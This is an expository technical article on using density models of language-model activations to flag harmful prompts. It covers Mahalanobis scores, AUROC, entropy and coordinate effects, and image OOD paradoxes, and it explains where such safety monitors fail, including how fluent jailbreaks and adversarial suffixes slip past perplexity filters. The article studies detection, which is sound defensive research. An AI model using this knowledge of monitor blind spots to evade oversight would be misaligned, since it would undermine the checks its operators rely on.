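# Does the likelihood of a language model's activations show whether a request is harmful?

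## What a density model of activations measures

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A density model of activations is a separate statistical model fitted to a collection of these lists. It assigns any new list a likelihood, which is high where the collection was crowded and low where it was sparse or empty. Several proposals for making language models safer use this likelihood to detect harmful prompts. The developer gathers prompts known to be acceptable, fits a density model to their activations, and treats any prompt with a low likelihood as a possible attack or harmful request. The method is attractive because it requires no examples of harm. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that catalogues of known threats always lag behind attackers, so a defence should learn what safe use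 looks like and flag departures from it.

That argument needs a factual premise which no amount of statistics can supply, namely that harmful prompts land where safe ones are rare.

### From a prompt to a vector

A prompt enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Both parts read from a running vector and add their result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of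 dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In the notation of *False Sense of Security* (2025), the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l + \text{MLP}^l .$$

A model with 24 layers therefore produces 720 hidden states for a prompt of 30 tokens. A density model usually scores one vector per prompt, so researchers have to choose which one to use.

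Many detectors use the activations at the last token, because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. Others average over all tokens, as *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does with the second-to-last layer. Averaging can dilute a signal confined to a few words, and in *SALLIE* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, the last token gave better results than the average in three of four settings. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that the advantage depends on how the model was trained. They paired a safety classifier with a density score and measured the average share of failures that the pair caught. When they computed the density score on the classifier's own activations, the pair caught 44.8% using the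 last token and 39.3% using the average over tokens. With activations from the same model before safety training, the figures were 39.4% and 39.3%. The difference probably arose because the classifier had learned to produce its classification at the last token.

"The last token" is ambiguous, because chat models add formatting markers after the user's words. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the whole input cluster by whether the model then refuses. Two detectors described as using "the last token" may therefore measure different things.

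The choice of layer also matters. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average. The tasks were things like classifying and clustering ordinary text, so the result is a reason to try intermediate layers, but it doesn't show which layers best distinguish harmful requests.

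### Fitting a density to safe prompts

A one-class detector learns only from normal examples and flags whatever fits them badly. Llorente-Saguer (2026) built a simple one in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*. It records the last token's residual stream at one layer of a small Qwen model for 200 prompts from a public set of everyday instructions. It then finds the direction along which those 200 vectors vary most and measures the angle between each vector and that direction. The density model is a Gaussian (a bell curve) fitted to the 200 angles. A new prompt's alarm score is the negative logarithm of the density at its angle, so rare angles score high.

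In the larger of the two models tested, safe prompts average an angle of 1.17 radians, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. A new prompt at 1.80 radians is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, where the density is about a fifteenth of its peak. The detector flags the prompt if its score exceeds a threshold, which the operator can set without any harmful data. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator uses the score that only 1% of held-out safe prompts exceed.

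Harmful examples can still influence a detector when none are used to fit it. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer that best separated harmful from safe prompts in the evaluation set, so the choice of layer depended on labelled harmful examples. The effect here is small, since the measure of separation varied by less than 0.08 across all layers.

Most detectors keep more of the vector than one angle and fit a Gaussian in all $D$ dimensions. Such a Gaussian has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the reference vectors spread in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. Its log-density at a point $x$ is

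$$\log p(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\,d(x)^2, \qquad d(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The quantity $d(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean measured in units of the data's spread. The first two terms are the same for every prompt, and the third falls as the distance grows. Under a single Gaussian, sorting prompts by Mahalanobis distance therefore gives exactly the reverse of sorting them by likelihood. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) both use this equivalence to score a language model's internal vectors.

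In a cloud of points with a standard deviation of 10 from east to west and 1 from north to south, a point 10 units east of the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 and is quite ordinary. A point 10 units north is just as far from the centre in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 10 and its log-density is 49.5 lower.

Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. In 1,024 dimensions the matrix has more than half a million separate entries, and with fewer reference prompts than dimensions it has no inverse, so the distance is undefined. Engineers solve this by adding a small constant to the diagonal or by first projecting the vectors onto fewer dimensions. Llorente-Saguer's single angle avoids the problem. Distances from the centre of the cloud are also larger in high dimensions than intuition suggests. Feng and colleagues report typical Mahalanobis distances between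 50 and 100, because nearly all samples lie in a shell some way from the mean, called the typical set.

The Gaussian is an assumption made largely for convenience. *How is BERT surprised?* justifies it as the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions beyond a known mean and covariance, but notes that embeddings do not always follow it. The mismatch is clearest when the reference vectors form several clusters, because their mean can fall in the empty space between them. *Rainproof* (2022) shows such clusters in the hidden features of text generators. A Gaussian mixture handles clusters by combining several Gaussians, each with its own centre and weight. A nearest-neighbour score assumes no formula for the density and uses the distance from a new vector to the closest reference vectors. Deep generative models learn the shape of the density from large numbers of activations.

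### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, researchers score a set of safe prompts and a set of harmful ones, then compare the scores. The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen safe one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

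The AUROC can fall below 0.5, which means that harmful prompts tend to look more normal than safe ones. Suppose four safe prompts score 2, 5, 7 and 9, and three harmful ones score 3, 4 and 6. The harmful prompt has the higher score in only four of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33. An operator who knew this could reverse the score and get 0.67, but knowing it takes labelled harmful examples, which a one-class detector is supposed to do without. A Gaussian mixture that Ganguly and colleagues ran as a baseline got 0.27 on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, so the safe prompt had the higher score in nearly three-quarters of pairs.

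The choice of distance measure alone can change the AUROC substantially. With 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.944 using Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 using Euclidean distance. They computed both distances on vectors from text encoders, separate models that summarise a text as one vector, not on the hidden states of the chat model they wanted to protect.

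AUROC averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. A detector can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In tests by Ganguly and colleagues on a set of online comments, OpenAI's moderation service reached an AUROC of 0.89 but flagged 86% of the safe prompts at 95% recall.

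Feng and colleagues instead fix the false positive rate and report recall at 1% false positives. They set the threshold so that it flags one safe prompt in a hundred, then measure the share of harmful prompts that score above it. In the toy example, a threshold that flags only the safe prompt with score 9 catches no harmful prompts. This measure is closest to the conditions of real use, where harm is rare. If 100 prompts in 100,000 are harmful, a detector with 1% false positives and 50% recall raises about 1,050 alarms, of which 50 are for harmful prompts.

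### Unfamiliar, adversarial, harmful

Low likelihood means by construction that a prompt's vector is unlike those in the reference set, according to the fitted density. The safety argument depends on it meaning more than that. Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts are "by definition *out-of-distribution*, as they must deviate from natural language", and they group adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries into one class to be detected. But a prompt can be unfamiliar, built to defeat a model's safeguards, or harmful without being either of the other two.

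A Swahili request for a soup recipe is harmless, but it is unfamiliar to a detector that has seen only English. Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili, and a safety classifier alone flagged none of them. After the researchers added a Mahalanobis score, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of the translations.

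Suppose someone adds a string of nonsense characters to the question "What is the capital of Peru?", and a search program found that string by trial and error to weaken a model's refusals. The prompt is adversarially constructed, but an honest answer harms nobody. The string also makes the text unfamiliar, which is why filters based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, work well against suffixes of this kind. Llorente-Saguer notes that these filters fail against jailbreaks in fluent prose. A jailbreak is a prompt constructed to make a model fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, and a well-written story or a plausible appeal to authority shows few surface signs of being one. If the same story were wrapped around the question about Peru, the prompt would be adversarially constructed but neither harmful nor strange on its surface.

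The request "Write a friendly message that will get my elderly neighbour to tell me her banking password" is harmful because of its purpose. Its grammar is ordinary, it contains no trick, and people often ask for friendly messages. A detector of unusual inputs will catch it only if its purpose moves the hidden state to a region that safe requests rarely reach. Feng and colleagues use a classifier to assess whether a request is safe and a separate density score to assess whether it resembles what has been seen before.

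### The choice of reference set

Whether a request is harmful also depends on the policy applied to it. Perhaps a hospital's assistant should answer a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller and a homework helper should refuse it. If both products run the same model on the same text, the hidden state is identical, so the policy can affect the density score only through the choice of reference prompts. Views of harm also differ between cultures. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which sorts web pages by a taxonomy of harms, gives the example of a page recommending head massage, which may offend readers who hold the head sacred.

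The same work shows that ordinary text includes harmful writing, so it isn't a clean reference. It labelled 3 million web pages and classed 4.1% of those from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, as toxic. The shares were 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two filtered collections used to train language models. A further 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb discussed harmful subjects without being toxic, as news and health pages do. A density model fitted to text like this will give a fairly high likelihood to some harmful writing, and an even higher one to words about harm.

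Some detectors deliberately include harmful examples in the reference. *AdaptiveGuard* computes one mean for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones, then scores a new prompt by its distance to the nearer mean. A well-known kind of harmful request is close to the unsafe mean, so it gets a low novelty score. This is intended, because the ordinary classifier should already recognise it. When the reference contains only curated safe prompts, the designer hopes the same request will score high.

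Small changes to the reference data can greatly change what a density model flags. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili samples to the data behind their Mahalanobis score, it flagged 7.6% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, down from 98.4%. Its average recall on real failures stayed at 44.8%.

Let $R$ be a reference set, $p_R$ a density fitted to its hidden states, and $s_R(x) = -\log p_R(x)$ the alarm score of a prompt $x$. The question is whether, among the prompts a model receives, the probability that a prompt is harmful rises with $s_R(x)$, and for which choices of $R$. The answer depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the density. A high score is evidence of harm if most unfamiliar prompts come from attackers, but very weak evidence if most come from people writing in a language the developer forgot to include in $R$.

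## What probability theory allows likelihood to show

Whether the chance of harm rises with the alarm score depends on two densities, and a one-class detector estimates only one of them. Let $p(x\mid\text{safe})$ be the density of hidden states across safe prompts, $p(x\mid\text{harmful})$ their density across harmful ones, and $\pi$ the share of incoming prompts that are harmful. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a prompt with hidden state $x$ is harmful:

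$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p(x\mid\text{safe})}.$$

The prior odds of harm are the same for every prompt, so the ranking depends only on the likelihood ratio. If 1% of prompts are harmful and a certain hidden state is seven times as common among harmful prompts as among safe ones, a prompt that produces that state has odds of 7 to 99 of being harmful, a probability of 6.6%.

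### The condition for low density to mean harm

Ranking prompts by low safe density uses only the denominator of the ratio. It gives the right order if the ratio always falls as the safe density rises across hidden states.

In the simplest case, harmful prompts would be spread evenly across the whole space. The ratio of harmful to safe density would then be a constant divided by the safe density, and no method could beat ranking prompts by how low their safe density is. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) states this as a theorem, showing that a density threshold catches the most evenly spread anomalies possible at any given rate of false alarms. Many classic detectors implicitly assume that normal data is concentrated and anomalies are equally likely anywhere, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow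 Anomaly Detection*. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) credits Steinwart and colleagues (2005) with the observation that finding low-density regions amounts to classifying normal data against an assumed distribution of anomalies. So a density detector fitted only to safe prompts still implicitly assumes that harmful prompts are spread evenly.

An even spread is a poor guess for harmful requests, because people write them in ordinary language about a limited range of subjects, though it may be reasonable for the faults of a machine that can break in many unrelated ways.

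Low density can also identify harmful prompts that are not uniformly distributed. Suppose the harmful density is proportional to a power of the safe one, $p(x\mid\text{harmful}) \propto p(x\mid\text{safe})^a$. The likelihood ratio is then proportional to $p(x\mid\text{safe})^{a-1}$. When $a=0$, harmful prompts are uniformly distributed. When $a$ is between 0 and 1, they are most common where safe prompts are but more spread out, and ranking prompts by low density still gives the same order as the likelihood ratio. When $a$ is above 1, they are more tightly packed than safe prompts, and the detector reverses that order. If safe prompts follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and $a>0$, harmful prompts follow a Gaussian with the same centre and variance $1/a$, so the detector ranks prompts correctly only if harmful prompts vary more than safe ones.

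Harmful prompts may also be shifted in one direction from safe ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use a one-dimensional example in which normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Here the normal data can represent safe prompts and the foreign data harmful ones. The points $-2$ and $2$ have the same density under the safe distribution, so a density detector gives them the same score. But the likelihood ratio of harmful to safe is $e^{2x-2}$, which is 7.4 at $x=2$ and about 1/400 at $x=-2$. The detector's AUROC is 0.855, whereas sorting by $x$ gives 0.921, the highest any score can achieve in this example.

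Li and colleagues then ask which Gaussian with variance 1 a designer should fit to the normal data for detection. A mean of 0 fits the data best, but detection is best as the mean goes to minus infinity, where the model describes the data terribly. Detection is best there because the likelihood falls steadily from left to right. They found the same conflict between fit and detection when they fitted Gaussian mixtures to the internal features of an image classifier. As they moved the covariance from its fitted value towards the identity matrix, the model described normal images less well but got steadily better at detecting a set of foreign images. A developer therefore can't choose between density models by checking which gives held-out safe prompts the higher likelihood.

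*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives a starker example. The in-distribution data are samples from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. The out-of-distribution data are the same points moved onto the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal, each kept at its original distance from the centre. The Gaussian's density depends only on that distance, so both groups have the same distribution of likelihoods, and likelihood separates them no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Yet comparing the two coordinates would separate the groups without error, because an ordinary sample practically never falls exactly on the line.

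Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that for any test that scores one point at a time, there is some foreign distribution that it can detect no better than by guessing, even when the designer has the exact density of normal data. No detector can be good at finding everything unlike its reference set, so its designer has to specify which differences matter. For safety, these are the ways harmful prompts actually differ from the reference set.

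### Entropy and average likelihood

The case of tightly packed harmful prompts has a general form that needs no Gaussians. Let $p$ be the safe density and $q$ the density of some other group of prompts. The average log-likelihood of the other group under the safe model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] = \int q\log p\,dx = \int q\log q\,dx - \int q\log\frac{q}{p}\,dx = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

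The entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out $q$ is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how badly $p$ describes data from $q$; it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For safe prompts under a perfect safe model the divergence vanishes, and the average is just $-H(p)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x)] = H(p) - H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

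The other group has a higher average likelihood than safe prompts whenever its entropy is lower than theirs by more than the divergence. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use this identity to explain why models trained on varied photographs can give higher likelihoods to simpler images of another kind. The divergence term lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar data, as a designer would want. The entropy term doesn't depend on how familiar the data is, and it can be larger than the divergence.

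Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical collection of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog a hundredth of the likelihood it gives each cat. The dogs score lower because their share of the probability is split among more breeds, although they are no less normal than the cats.

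A higher mean doesn't guarantee that most individual prompts score higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Let $\mu$ be the other group's average log-likelihood minus that of the safe prompts, and let $\sigma^2$ be the sum of the two groups' variances. If $\mu$ is positive, a random member of the other group has a higher likelihood than a random safe prompt with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. This bound is close to 1 when the entropy gap is large and log-likelihoods vary little within each group.

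Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the explanation by adding noise, which raises entropy, to images that were unlike a model's training images but had wrongly been given high likelihoods. Detection went from worse than chance to almost perfect. This agrees with the identity, but noise also makes the images less like the training images, so the divergence probably rose too, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

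Whether harmful prompts are less varied than safe ones depends on which prompts are compared. A benchmark of harmful requests, all of them short imperative sentences, might well occupy a smaller region of activation space than a reference set that runs from recipes to tax questions. That would explain the AUROC of 0.27 that Ganguly and colleagues reported for a Gaussian mixture on AdvBench, though other causes could produce the same figure.

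### The same prompts in other coordinates

A probability density is an amount of probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. If an invertible function $f$ turns each point $x$ into $y=f(x)$, the density at the new point is

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

The density falls where $f$ stretches the axis, because the same probability covers more length, and rises where $f$ squeezes it. In many dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces the slope $f'(x)$.

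A change of coordinates can reverse which of two points has the lower density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a standard Gaussian variable $x$ and the new coordinate $y=e^{-x}$. At $x=-1$ and $x=2$, the original densities are 0.242 and 0.054, so a detector that flags low density would rank the second point as more anomalous. To get the density in $y$, we divide each original density by the size of the slope of $e^{-x}$, which is 2.72 at the first point and 0.135 at the second. The new densities are 0.089 and 0.399. The first point now has the lower density, by the same factor of about 4.5, and the detector would rank it as more anomalous even though the points, the distribution they came from and the information in them are unchanged.

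A different function removes the ranking. If $y$ is the share of the distribution below $x$, then $y$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so all its values have the same density.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a change of coordinates can produce any ranking at all. Choose any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, and define

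$$f(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt.$$

The slope of $f$ at $x$ is $p_X(x)/s(x)$, so the density in the new coordinates is $p_X(x)$ divided by that slope, which is $s(x)$. In many dimensions, it is enough to change only one coordinate this way. Keeping the overall distribution fixed doesn't help. For a standard Gaussian in two or more dimensions, a continuous, invertible map can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. A developer who trains an encoder to produce a perfect Gaussian therefore still has no control over which prompts end up in its tails.

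Kasieczka and colleagues note that a linear change of coordinates preserves the order of densities, because its slope is the same everywhere and it divides them all by the same number. Rotating a model's hidden states or rescaling each coordinate therefore doesn't change how a detector that uses the exact density ranks requests. Any invertible change of coordinates leaves likelihood ratios unchanged, because the slope appears in both densities and cancels.

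But ordinary preprocessing is often non-linear. In Llorente-Saguer's one-angle detector, angles of 0.54 and 1.80 radians get equal alarm scores because they are equally far from the mean. If the same fitted distribution were expressed in terms of the cosine of the angle, which carries the same information, the density at 0.54 radians would be 1.9 times the density at 1.80. Kasieczka and colleagues found a much larger effect in simulated particle collisions, where physicists may record masses either directly or as logarithms. They fitted a density model to each version and selected the rarest 1% of events. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

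### Objections from support and from meaning

Zhang and colleagues object that these results apply only to points that normal data could produce. If safe prompts can never produce a certain hidden state, its true density under safe prompts is zero in any coordinates. The KL divergence is then infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy. On this view, a density model that assigns higher density to foreign data has estimated the density wrongly.

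A small error in a fitted model can give foreign items higher likelihoods than safe ones. Suppose a million safe items each have a true probability of one in a million, and 10,000 foreign items have a true probability of zero. A fitted model moves 1% of the total probability from the safe items to the foreign ones, spread equally. Each foreign item now has a probability of 1.00 in a million and each safe item 0.99 in a million, so every foreign item scores higher than every safe one. The average log-likelihood of safe data has dropped by only 0.01, which a developer could easily miss.

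Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether two real distributions are completely separate. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise would make them overlap. The dispute matters for what researchers should try to improve, but it is little help to someone running a detector, because the objection depends on some points having zero density. The usual density models, including every Gaussian, assign positive density to every point.

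A more practical objection is that nobody chooses coordinates to fool a detector. Training shapes a language model's hidden states to be useful for processing text, and Ruff and colleagues explain why this could matter. In raw pixels, a dog can resemble certain cats more closely than those cats resemble each other, so detecting the dog among cats requires a representation based on meaning. If hidden states place prompts with similar purposes close together, low density in that space might be informative, even though low density is not informative in general.

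This is correct, and Le Lan and Dinh's theorems don't contradict it, because they rule out a guarantee that holds for every representation without showing that any particular one fails. But a representation's usefulness for one task is weak evidence that it will be useful for another. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, its internal features overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because training had not required it to separate the two, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. A language model's hidden states could similarly fail to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones if training did not require it.

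### An example in 4,096 dimensions

The effects of entropy and direction become extreme in spaces as large as a language model's. Suppose that the hidden states of safe prompts follow a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along every axis, and that the developer has fitted it perfectly. The log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{4096}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 .$$

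Only the squared distance from the centre, $\|x\|^2$, varies between prompts. The example applies to every Gaussian, because a linear change of coordinates turns any Gaussian into a standard one and preserves the ranking. The distances below are therefore Mahalanobis distances.

For a safe prompt, $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of 4,096 squared coordinates that each average 1. Its mean is 4,096 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\times 4096}$, or about 90.5. A typical safe prompt is therefore 64 units from the centre, and nearly all are between 62 and 66.

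The density is highest at the centre. The log-density there exceeds that of a typical safe prompt by $4096/2 = 2{,}048$ nats (units of natural logarithm), so the density is about $10^{889}$ times as high. No safe prompt lands near the centre, though, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 4,096 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$, while halving the distance from the centre from 64 units to 32 raises the density by a factor of only about $10^{667}$.

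The region where samples do land is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the standard definition from information theory, in which a sequence of $N$ independent samples is typical if its average negative log-density is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the entropy. For a single point the condition is

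$$\bigl|-\log p(x) - H(p)\bigr| \le \epsilon .$$

For the standard Gaussian this simplifies to $\tfrac12\bigl|\,4096-\|x\|^2\,\bigr|\le\epsilon$, which describes a thin shell of radius 64. With $\epsilon$ at 136, three standard deviations of the log-density, the shell contains about 99.7% of safe prompts. It excludes the centre, even though that is the densest point.

Suppose harmful prompts form a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.9 along each axis. Their squared distance averages $0.81\times 4096 \approx 3{,}318$, which is 778 less than for safe prompts, so their log-density under the safe density is about 389 nats higher on average. The entropy identity gives the same figure. The harmful cluster's entropy is lower by $-4096\ln 0.9 \approx 432$ nats and its divergence from the safe density is about 42 nats, a difference of 389 nats before rounding.

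The combined standard deviation of the two log-densities is about 58 nats, so the gap is more than six standard deviations wide. The density detector scores practically every harmful prompt as more normal than every safe one, and because this ranking is backwards, its AUROC is indistinguishable from 0. A 10% difference in spread is hard to notice along any single axis, but across 4,096 axes it adds up to separate the groups almost perfectly.

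Reversing the score would fix this, but it would not help when harmful prompts differ from safe ones only in their mean. Suppose both groups have the same spread, but the harmful mean is shifted 3 units along one axis. The shift adds 9 to the average squared distance from the safe mean, but that squared distance has a standard deviation of about 90 within each group. The density score therefore has an AUROC of 0.53, while a detector that used only the coordinate on the shifted axis would reach 0.98.

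| Harmful prompts | Average log-density compared with safe prompts | AUROC, alarm for low density | AUROC, best possible alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the centre | 2,048 nats higher | 0 | 1 |
| Same centre, standard deviation 0.9 | 389 nats higher | about 0 | about 1 |
| Mean shifted by 3 along one axis | 4.5 nats lower | 0.53 | 0.98 |

The difference is larger still at a realistic threshold. With 1% false positives, the density score detects about 1.3% of the shifted harmful prompts, while the single coordinate detects 75%. The density score does so poorly because there are so many irrelevant axes. In one dimension, the same shift of 3 would give it an AUROC of 0.97. In 4,096 dimensions, the harmful mean would have to shift by nearly 17 units for the density score to match the single coordinate's performance at 3.

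Li and colleagues measured this dilution in the features of four image classifiers. Keeping only the most useful principal components, between 32 and 256 of them, raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign images, not just normal data, to find those components. In one classifier, the components that worked best for one foreign collection made detection of two others worse.

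## Experiments in which density models preferred foreign images

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed recognising unfamiliar data by fitting a density model to a neural network's training inputs and rejecting new inputs with low density. By 2018 deep generative models, neural networks that learn a distribution from many examples, could produce convincing images and seemed well suited to this task. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested several in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that the models often gave foreign images higher likelihoods than images of the kind they had trained on.

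### The reversal and its direction

The tests used pairs of public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. For each pair, the researchers trained a model on one collection and computed the likelihood of test images from both.

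The main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow turns an image into a vector of the same size through a series of reversible steps, and training pushes the distribution of these vectors towards a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is the Gaussian density of its vector multiplied by a volume term, which measures how much the network stretches space around that image.

Nalisnick and colleagues measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher likelihoods. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on house numbers. After training on FashionMNIST, it averaged 2.96 on new pictures of clothes and 1.83 on digits. Overfitting doesn't explain the higher likelihoods of the foreign images, because Glow averaged only slightly lower on its training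 images (3.39 for CIFAR-10 and 2.90 for FashionMNIST) than on new images of the same kind.

The gap is about one bit per value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the average log-likelihoods differ by about 3,300 bits. This corresponds to a density ratio of about $10^{994}$ in favour of the house numbers.

When the training and test datasets were swapped, the models ranked the images correctly. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers, and one trained on digits gave lower likelihoods to clothes than to digits. A developer who tested only these pairings would have concluded that the method works.

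The reversal also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

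*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) repeated such tests with a flow and a diffusion model, and measured how well low likelihood identified the foreign images. A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. Omniglot, in the last row, is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Training images | Foreign images | AUROC, flow | AUROC, diffusion model |
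|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |

The last row shows that the outcome can depend on the type of model as well as on the data. The flow scored the same foreign images as more normal than the training collection, while the diffusion model scored them as clearly abnormal.

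### Low contrast

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the plainest images had the highest likelihoods. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored a uniformly grey image at 0.589 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. This was far lower than the score for any collection of real images, while random noise scored 15.773.

Their explanation starts from two collections with the same average image. Let $p$ be the model's density, $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ the covariance matrices of the training images and the foreign images, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$ at the average image. A second-order approximation gives

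$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl[H\,(\Sigma_{\text{new}}-\Sigma_{\text{train}})\bigr].$$

Near a peak of the density, $\log p$ curves downwards in every direction, so images that vary less around the average stay closer to the peak and get higher likelihoods. For a simplified Glow, in which the volume term is the same for every image, the right-hand side reduces to a sum over the three colour channels. Each channel contributes a positive weight times the amount by which the training variance exceeds the foreign variance. The variances, summed over all pixels, were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, so the sum is positive whatever weights the network learns. The simplified Glow did give the SVHN house numbers the higher likelihood.

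The reversal persisted when the volume term could no longer vary, so it does not depend on variation in that term. The volume term had looked like the cause because, in the ordinary Glow, house numbers had much larger volume terms than CIFAR-10 images but slightly lower Gaussian densities.

To test the explanation directly, the researchers moved all pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers contrast but leaves the content recognisable. Likelihoods rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This is good evidence that contrast affects likelihood, but fading an image also makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so the test can't separate the effect of low variance from that of smoothness. The entropy identity also predicts an increase, without assuming that the two averages are equal.

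### Neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause in the flows' layers. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to predict the others. It subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor. When the prediction is good, the remainder is small, and the layer can multiply it by a large factor without moving the final vector far from the centre of the Gaussian. A larger factor increases the volume term, so an image gets a high likelihood when some of its pixels are easy to predict from the rest.

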